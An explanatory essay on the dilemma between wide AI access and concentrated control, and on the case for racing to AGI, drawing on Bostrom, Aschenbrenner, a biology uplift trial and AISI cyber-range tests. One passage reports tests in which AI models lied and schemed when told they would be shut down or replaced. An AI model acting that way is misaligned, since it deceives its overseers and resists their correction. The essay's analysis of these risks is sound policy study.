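# Wide Access or Concentrated Control: The Dilemma of Advanced AI and the Case for Racing

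## What is the dilemma, and what is the argument for racing?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does most cognitive work about as well as capable people, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). ("Superintelligence" means AI far beyond the human level.) In recent years, a number of writers have argued that AI this capable would create a dilemma: if almost anyone can use it, some people will use it to do harm on a massive scale, but if only a few can, they may come to rule everyone else.

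Over the same years, other writers and some US officials have argued that the United States has to build AGI before China does. Racing here means letting the goal of building AGI first override other goals, including safety. A company that works fast without doing this is not racing.

The dilemma and the argument for racing both assume that advanced AI will be an enormous source of power, but they are in tension. Whoever wins a race to AGI will either keep it or see it spread, and according to the dilemma both outcomes are bad. The race may therefore be pointless, but that conclusion does not follow immediately, for reasons that depend on the details of each argument.

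### The dilemma in premises

Written as a list, the dilemma runs like this:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever can use it freely great power to harm other people.
2. Either many people, malicious ones included, will be able to use it with nobody able to stop them (wide access), or a few people, firms or governments alone will command the most capable AI (concentrated control).
3. Under wide access, somebody will do mass harm.
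4. Under concentrated control, the few will dominate everyone else.
5. So advanced AI leads to mass harm or to domination, and both are bad.

The argument is valid: anyone who accepts the first four lines has to accept the fifth. All the disagreement is therefore about the premises.

Premise 3 depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing or absorbing that harm. If defenders can use AI to repair software or detect a new pathogen about as easily as attackers can use it to attack, wide access may be survivable. If they cannot, the world is roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "vulnerable", meaning that a small group can cause devastation. Premise 4 depends on how large a lead the few would have and what they would do with it.

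Premise 2 presents two alternatives, and it is probably the easiest premise to accept without noticing how much it implies. A company might let millions of people use its model through a website, but keep the model's parameters on its own servers and cut off anyone who asks for help with a pathogen. This is not wide access as defined above, because the company can still stop people from using the model. An open-weight model is different because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and its developer cannot recall them. Wide access and concentrated control can also exist together. A few firms might hold the best AI in the world while last year's version, still dangerous, circulates freely, so the "or" in premise 2 has to allow for both at once.

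Most people who press the dilemma speak of likelihoods rather than certainties, and a little arithmetic shows what survives when one weakens it in that way. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the two states comes about. Let *w* be the chance of wide access, *m* the chance of mass harm if access is wide, and *d* the chance of domination if control is concentrated. The overall chance of a bad outcome is then

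*wm* + (1 − *w*)*d*.

If *m* is 20% and *d* is 30%, to use invented numbers, the total lies between 20% and 30% whatever the value of *w*. A government can move the total within that range by opening or closing access, but it can't get below 20% that way. To do better, it would have to make one of the two states less dangerous or find a third. This is a good reason for people who accept the dilemma to look for a path between its two halves instead of picking one, as they often do.

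### Suleyman's version and Harris's version

The best-known statement of the dilemma is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. The wave is AI together with synthetic biology, which is the design and engineering of living organisms.

They argue from history that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and eventually spreads widely. They think the new technologies are even harder to hold back because they have uses in every field, improve very quickly, let small actors do outsized damage, and increasingly work without human direction. Given these features, the financial incentives and the rivalry between states, "containment", by which they mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology,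 looks impossible.

The first half of the dilemma is that uncontained spread leads to AI-assisted cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. Suleyman recalls a seminar, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, at which a professor explained that a DNA printer cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. The second half is that some governments, frightened by these risks, will try to slow the spread by watching everyone all the time. The book's two bad endings are therefore "openness-induced catastrophe" and "techno-authoritarian dystopia".

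Suleyman and Bhaskar reject leaving the technology alone as a way out of the dilemma. They doubt that states or companies would give up something so valuable, and they hold that societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable and collapse. The book's glossary therefore defines the dilemma more broadly than the list above, to include the danger of going without the new technologies as well as the danger of having them.

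The dystopia in this account comes largely from policing. A state could build a surveillance system to stop people from misusing AI without having any lead in AI over other states. Premise 4 instead describes a small group that dominates because it alone has the best AI. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect a version of that too. They predict that power will centralize and decentralize at the same time, producing vast new enterprises, stronger authoritarian states, and groups able to live outside the traditional structures of society. On their view, then, the world could easily get both bad outcomes.

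The seminar story is limited evidence because it is second-hand and about DNA synthesis rather than AI. *The Coming Wave* also concedes that the likelihood of each catastrophe may be small, and rests its case on how bad it would be. The argument relies more on the historical pattern. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review of the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs say that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. They still find the arguments that containment is impossible compelling, and object mainly to the remedies, several of which they find naive. For example, they say an "Apollo program" for AI safety treats a tangled social problem like a moonshot. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for a military journal, also think Suleyman is right about the problem but wrong to look to the nation-state for the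 answer, because no single state can contain a technology that almost anyone could eventually use. They add that states compete by choice and could choose to cooperate instead. Neither review discusses how likely mass harm or domination would be.

Tristan Harris, a technologist known for his earlier warnings about social media, presented a simpler version of the dilemma in a TED talk in Vancouver on April 9, 2025. The edited text is Harris (2025), *The Narrow Path*. He begins by arguing that AI is so powerful because an advance in general intelligence speeds up every science at once, whereas an advance in rocketry does nothing for biotechnology. He imagines a data center as a country of a million Nobel-level geniuses who never sleep, an image he takes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which by his count had around fifty such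 scientists for about five years.

Harris then draws two axes. On the "Let It Rip" axis, power spreads outward as developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business and sixteen-year-old gets the latest system. He thinks this would probably lead to chaos. On the "Lock It Down" axis, a few trusted companies or a state control the technology under heavy regulation, much like that for dangerous biology labs. This would probably lead to dystopia, and Harris asks whom anyone would trust with a million times more power than any other person or group has. He recommends a narrow path between the two, where power comes with matching responsibility.

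The chaos Harris describes in the talk includes floods of deepfakes, rising fraud, hacking that endangers critical infrastructure, and "dangerous new things with biology". Deepfakes and fraud are serious, but a society can survive a great deal of both. Only the hacking and the biological threats could plausibly reach the scale that premise 3 requires, so a listener could accept nearly everything Harris predicts for wide access and still reject premise 3. His diagram does have an advantage over a plain either-or. Because it has two axes, it can show power that is high on both or low on both, and it has room for a narrow path.

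Harris says this whole picture assumes that people can control AI at all, which he doubts. He points to tests in which AI models lied and schemed when told they would soon be shut down or replaced. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them, in ways those people cannot reverse. It can happen whether everyone has the technology or only one government does.

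Near the end of the talk, Harris says AI developers reason that "if I don't build it, someone else will." He considers this belief self-fulfilling, while people who favor racing think it is simply true. Harris reminds the audience that nations signed treaties to ban nuclear tests and protect the ozone layer, though he admits that AI is much harder.

### Who wants to race, and why

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but their paper *Against racing to AGI* gives the most useful reconstruction of the case for it. They define racing as making decisions about AI development primarily to reach AGI before others. An actor that races therefore avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work, and tries to slow its competitors.

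Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues at length for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He believes that the survival of the free world is at stake. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study relations with China, took up the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Reuters noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategy (Martina and Tong, 2024).

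The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Company leaders had used similar language. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the view that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

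Behind these calls the two critics find four assumptions.

*AGI is feasible soon.* If it were many decades away, few governments would reorganize their policy around it. By 2025 the heads of the leading companies were giving dates. Amodei had written that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said human-level AI was probably three to five years away. Both men sell the product, though the critics note that people with no such interest have made equally strong forecasts. Writers also define AGI differently. Suleyman and Bhaskar reserve the term for AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, a much higher standard than matching capable people at most work.

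*AGI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.* A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let its holder take control over all rivals. The argument is that AGI automates most labor, including research, which speeds up technology and the economy, and that economic and technological superiority then turns into military superiority. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead with which a US-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991.

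Without this second assumption, there would be competition but hardly a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race has a finish line, and nobody speaks of a race to have the largest economy because no particular size counts as winning. Losing would also be much less frightening, since the losers could catch up later or resist the leader together.

*It matters greatly who gets there first.* The common fear is that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to dominate the world permanently. Aschenbrenner's chapter describes a dictator whose robotic police never disobey and whose lie detectors find every dissenter. Such a dictator would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts, so his rule might never end, unlike past dictatorships. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and for that reason wants a world in which people can go on arguing,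 experimenting and correcting mistakes. He insists that he is not simply claiming that American values are the right ones. His argument is better than an appeal to national pride, and it has some appeal even for readers with no special loyalty to the United States.

This assumption can take a selfish form, that a country should race because losing would be bad for it, or a moral form, that it should race because its victory would be better for the world. The moral form is a stronger claim because it requires the winner to be good for other people as well. The two critics address the selfish form but think their objections also apply to the moral one.

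*Rivals are racing, or soon will be.* Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Martina and Tong that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day the commission's report appeared, a journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind its recommendation threadbare. Aschenbrenner's claim is more cautious than Helberg's. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen if and when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", which implies that it had not yet done so. He expected that it would, and that it could then catch up by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms.

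Advocates of racing usually grant that AGI is dangerous, so they need a reason to think that hurrying will not make the danger too great. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three considerations that favor racing. First, AGI that does what its users intend could cure diseases and raise incomes, and it is better to have those benefits early. Second, research on making AI do what people intend may depend on having powerful AI to study and to help with the work, in which case slower AI development would slow safety research too. Third, AI may eventually speed up AI research so much that each advance quickly leads to the next. This "intelligence explosion" would make AGI, and a decisive lead, arrive sooner than they would if progress continued at a steady rate.

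Aschenbrenner adds his own argument about safety, which is probably the best argument for racing. He thinks the worst case is a tie, because two governments that were level during an intelligence explosion could not risk pausing for anything. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months in the middle to make sure its systems were under control. He thinks a treaty would not hold, because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would. On this view, getting ahead now would let a country slow down later. But the argument does not guarantee that a government that had spent years putting speed first would actually slow down at the critical moment.

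In this argument, Aschenbrenner also answers the dilemma by choosing concentrated control, provided that a democracy has it. He shares the worry about wide access, because he expects cheap new weapons and fears that North Korea or terrorists will get them. He wants the United States to lead and to use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he believes it did with nuclear weapons.

The White House plan uses the same vocabulary but is a different sort of document. According to its introduction, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan seeks to export American AI to allies while keeping adversaries from free-riding on it. It also has a section encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, which the Open Source Initiative welcomed in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Since adversaries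 can download open-weight models as easily as allies can, encouraging these models makes sense as a way to have the whole world build on American products, but little sense as a way to gain sole command of AGI.

### The prisoner's dilemma

People who favor racing often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this model, each of two sides does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express it with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

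| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call this a "dominant" strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

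Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Racing dominates whenever racing alone beats joint restraint (here 4 against 3) and joint racing beats being the only one to hold back (here 2 against 0). Both conditions follow from the assumptions behind racing. A lone racer gets 4 because AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, and the side left behind gets 0 because it matters so much who holds that advantage.

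The argument for racing depends little on the fourth assumption, that rivals are racing. Let *q* be the probability that B races. A's expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q* if it races and 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 3*q* if it holds back. Racing is better by 1 + *q*, which is positive for every value of *q*. So if the payoffs really have this order, A should race even if B is certain to hold back.

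Few advocates talk that way in public. They usually present racing as a response to China, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves write that there would be no urgent need to race if nobody else planned to. Someone who would really stop if the other side stopped is instead describing the payoffs of a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too.

The table also leaves out a lot. Its two players each choose once between two options, without talking to each other. It shows only what happens to them and omits everyone else, including the people a new pathogen would kill or a victorious government would rule.

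### Where the two arguments meet

If the United States gets to AGI first, other states may still steal the parameters or work out the methods themselves, or the developer may publish an open-weight model. If access spreads in any of these ways, the United States seems to lose its advantage, which was the only reason the lone racer's payoff was 4. Aschenbrenner saw this problem. Axios, in its summary *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes his prediction that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He wants the labs locked down because, on his account, the race is hardly worth winning without security.

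Still, "seems to vanish" is the strongest claim justified so far. A two-year lead might give the leader enough time to use it, and then it would not matter much if rivals had the same AI in the third year. The objection also doesn't apply to the prize that the White House plan describes, since a country can set the world's standards with software that everyone is free to use.

If access does not spread, the winner keeps its decisive advantage and can dominate everyone else. Premise 4 is a warning about this power, and fear of it explains the loser's 0 in the table. A rival who expects to lose therefore has a strong reason to race harder, or to sabotage the leader before it finishes. The advocates reply that a democracy would use the power well. Yet Aschenbrenner also writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power", and that applies to Americans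 too. An agency, a company or a president would hold the power, rather than the American people as a whole, and most Americans would be among the dominated.

The claim that all this undermines the race could mean either of two things. It could mean that racing is unwise because a country or company that races ends up worse off than it could have been, even if its rivals are racing. Or it could mean that the contest does not have the structure of an arms race, because the payoffs are not in the order shown in the table or because there is no prize to race for. Either can be true without the other, since a real arms race can be foolish to join, and a country might have reasons to hurry even without an arms race, such as getting new medicines sooner.

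If access to AGI spreads quickly, there is less temptation to race while others hold back, and so less reason to think the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If control stays concentrated, the temptation and the fear both remain, and the fear may well grow. Someone who expects AGI to stay in a few hands therefore cannot use the dilemma between wide access and concentrated control by itself to show that there is no arms race. They would have to show instead that racing is a mistake.

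## Could wide access let a small group do mass harm?

Premise 3 of the dilemma is that if many people can use advanced AI and nobody can stop them, somebody will do mass harm. For that to happen, somebody has to want to do it, AI has to make them able to, and everyone else has to fail to prevent it or contain the damage. People who argue about premise 3 often focus on one of these conditions and assume the others are met.

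Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-developed theory behind the premise, but the paper is about dangerous technology in general, and only a small part of it is about AI.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had let anyone set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this "easy nukes" story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who in real life conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and tries to keep it secret. He can't get his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining spreads the secret. If the US government bans nuclear physics, spies and disgruntled employees leak the idea, or scientists abroad discover it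 themselves. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, and police raid homes for them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

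The world is in that condition now, and it has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". (His remedies, which involve much more policing and global governance, belong to the question of whether guarding against one danger brings on the other.)

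The black ball that matters for wide access is Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. His other types involve states with strong reasons to strike first, many people who each do a little damage, and accidents. None of these requires everyone to have dangerous tools.

The easier it is to cause harm, the less destructive each act has to be to create a Type-1 vulnerability. If anyone could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable, because although each person could destroy only a city or so, hundreds probably would. If making a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that would kill billions after a single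 release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years, since only one group would have to succeed.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Premise 3 requires far less harm than that. An attack that killed a million people would surely count as mass harm, though it would not meet Bostrom's definition.

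Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as limited as they are. Nielsen says that he implicitly believed this for most of his life and has come to doubt it.

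One reason to believe in a friendly world is that if there were a simple recipe for catastrophe, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen replies that chance covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, whereas somebody who understands a subject can search where the dangerous ones are likely to be. AI that does science well would be very good at this kind of search. Nielsen also points out that a recipe's danger depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already deal with it.

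In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or hacking, though many people in the technology industry said they could. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one living 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one.

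Hanson's objection is a good one against anyone who says technology has been making individuals steadily more destructive, because some sign of that should have shown up by 2018. It has less force against Bostrom, because a black ball would be a break with the past. In the easy nukes story, there is no trend before Szilard's discovery either. Hanson also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from extreme and unlikely cases, and that someone could invent equally extreme scenarios in which more governance is the disaster. This is fair, but it concerns what to do if the danger is real or might be.

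### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom says it almost follows from the law of large numbers that somebody would use an easy means of mass destruction. Suppose *N* people are able to do mass harm, and each has the same small chance *p* of attempting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

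If *p* is one in ten million, the results are as follows.

| People able to do it | Expected attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

Mass harm is therefore very unlikely when only a thousand specialists can cause it, but nearly certain when a hundred million equally well-behaved people can. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reasons this way in an essay that Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes. He thinks there are potentially many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

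The figure of one in ten million is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter, but he gives no data, and not everyone willing to cause mass harm will attempt it in a given year. David Manheim, who founded a research organization on humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that terrorism is rare because "most people don't want to do terrorism", and those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources.

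Better AI tools will change little if attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, but they could change a lot if attacks are rare because the people who want to carry them out can't. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Bostrom points out that both Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

A large population is safe only if intent is also extremely rare. If *p* were a hundred times smaller, at one in a billion, a hundred million capable people would still produce a 9.5% chance of an attempt each year and about 63% over a decade. Making people nicer doesn't help much, since halving *p* from one in ten million only lowers the bottom row of the table to 99.3%. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5% or 10%.

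But an attempt can fail. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody interferes, and let *N* now count everyone who can use the AI, whether or not they could do harm with it. The chance of at least one success in a year becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that *s* is tiny for unskilled people, because making a biological weapon takes many steps and every one has to work. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, all seven will work less than 1% of the time. She concludes that AI help with a few steps would still leave the overall odds extremely low.

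That is right for one person. But with ten attempts expected each year, her figure for *s* (1 in 128) implies about a 7.5% chance that at least one succeeds in a given year, and 54% over ten years. So Olvera shows that any particular would-be attacker will almost certainly fail, but premise 3's opponents need more than that if there are many attackers.

If defenses stop a fraction *b* of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, *ps* becomes *ps*(1 − *b*). Suppose the attackers are skilled enough that all ten of those attempts would succeed without defenses. Defenses would then have to stop 99.9% of them to bring the yearly risk down to about 1%. Three separate layers that each stop 90% would achieve this, provided that attempts that get through one layer are no more likely than others to get through the next.

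The assumption that attackers act independently is also doubtful. Bostrom expects imitation, since one attack would give others the idea. But a failed first attempt would presumably alarm governments into acting to prevent a second.

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two self-described long-standing proponents of technological progress, casts doubt on this whole way of arguing. It says that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind claims that seem precise. In the writers' experience with environmental issues, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the useful remedies are closer at hand and less sweeping. This is a good objection to putting guesses into the formula and presenting the result as a forecast, since the formula only shows which quantities matter. But the writers, who are skeptical of the idea of AI with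 its own motives, think the debate about it has drawn attention away from the more obvious danger that governments, criminals and other groups will use AI to do terrible damage.

### Evidence from biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. Nobody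 taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

The study's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. However, people with AI tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

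After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling. The analysis was also not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

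AI may still have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does count against the very large effect that some people had feared from the models of mid-2025.

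If AI made every step of a long chain 1.4 times as likely to work, the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps would rise from 50% to about 71%, and the chance of completing the whole chain would rise from under 1% to about 9%. But the trial gives little support for such compounding. The model's estimate was a 1.32-fold increase in the chance of completing all three core tasks, no higher than its estimate for a single task.

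AI may have helped so little because the work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation, since it is easier to watch someone handle cells than to read about it. But Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models also often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarized by Homeland Security Newswire, also found frequent incorrect advice. Better models may help novices a good deal if wrong answers were the main obstacle, but may not help much if it was lack of practice.

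Models have become better at answering questions. Hindustan Times describes a SecureBio test of 322 difficult questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. It is odd that the novices did so much worse than the models they had access to, but perhaps they did not know which questions to ask or which answers to trust. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) goes further, saying that AI is helping non-experts succeed at lab work that was previously out of their reach. That is hard to reconcile with the trial's main result, though less so with its finding that people with AI got further.

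The trial also left out some of the difficulties a serious attacker would face and some of the resources they would have. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were easier than their real equivalents. But each participant worked alone and had only 39 four-hour sessions, while Bostrom's imaginary team of five works for a year. The trial also did not test people who already have training, whom Amodei also worries about because AI might let them do something worse than they otherwise could. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. All the models used in the trial were available by August 2025 and were well behind the best models by late 2026.

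### Evidence from computer security

The evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks is stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

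Both networks were small and nobody was defending them. AISI had already given the model network access, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April that the model could attack weakly defended systems, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The range had much stronger protections, and its builders did not plant a route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run of the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

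Even this range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one important set of Windows defenses for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services or real users. AISI also found a mistake in the range's router that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Separately, AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards.

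Real networks can also be easier to attack than the simulated one, because they often contain old, forgotten systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human helper might have improved them.

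Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra separately, similarly concludes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers with the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own tests found that the model could discover and use previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* notes that the results came from a special access setting, not the version ordinary customers get. A later section examines this kind of restricted release.

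None of these tests measured mass harm. Taking over a company's network can ruin the company, but it does not kill a million people. To do harm on that scale, an attacker would probably have to disrupt power, water or hospitals in many places at once, for a long time. Cooling Tower is the closest of the ranges to that kind of attack.

*p* is also far higher for an ordinary hack than for a biological attack, because many people who would never want to kill anyone are happy to steal. At $168 each, a thousand cyberattacks would cost only $168,000 in computing. If biological attacks are or become moderately easy, they fit Bostrom's worry about moderately easy extreme harm. Cyberattacks look more like easy moderate harm, which becomes mass harm only if there are a great many attacks and defenders can't keep up.

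### Offense and defense

Whether they can keep up depends on the offense-defense balance. People use this term in several ways, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including the incentive to attack, the damage attacks do, and the difficulty of each side's task. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a more exact definition. They define the balance as the ratio *D*/*A*, where *D* is what the defender spends and *A* is the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a chosen level of success. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio would mean an easier attack.

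Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this ratio often changes as both sides spend more, though theorists have often neglected such changes and one earlier definition implies that the ratio stays the same. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growing investment first helps the attacker and then, past some point, the defender. When investment is low, the attacker can find gaps in the defense and concentrate on them. A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an army can walk around it. Doubling the wall to cover the whole border gives much more than twice the protection because it leaves no gaps.

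As a simplified example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^10. When *x* is 10%, the attacker gets in 61% of the time. This rises to 94% when *x* is 50%, but falls to about 9% when *x* is 99%. AI that improved both sides' ability to find flaws at the same rate would therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

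There is some reason to think that defenders will use AI in this way. In another AISI experiment, a model found a five-step way for an ordinary user of a computing system to reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers doubted that a routine review would have found the flaw. Defenders also have the advantage that they need to fix a flaw in a program only once and can then send the fix to all its users.

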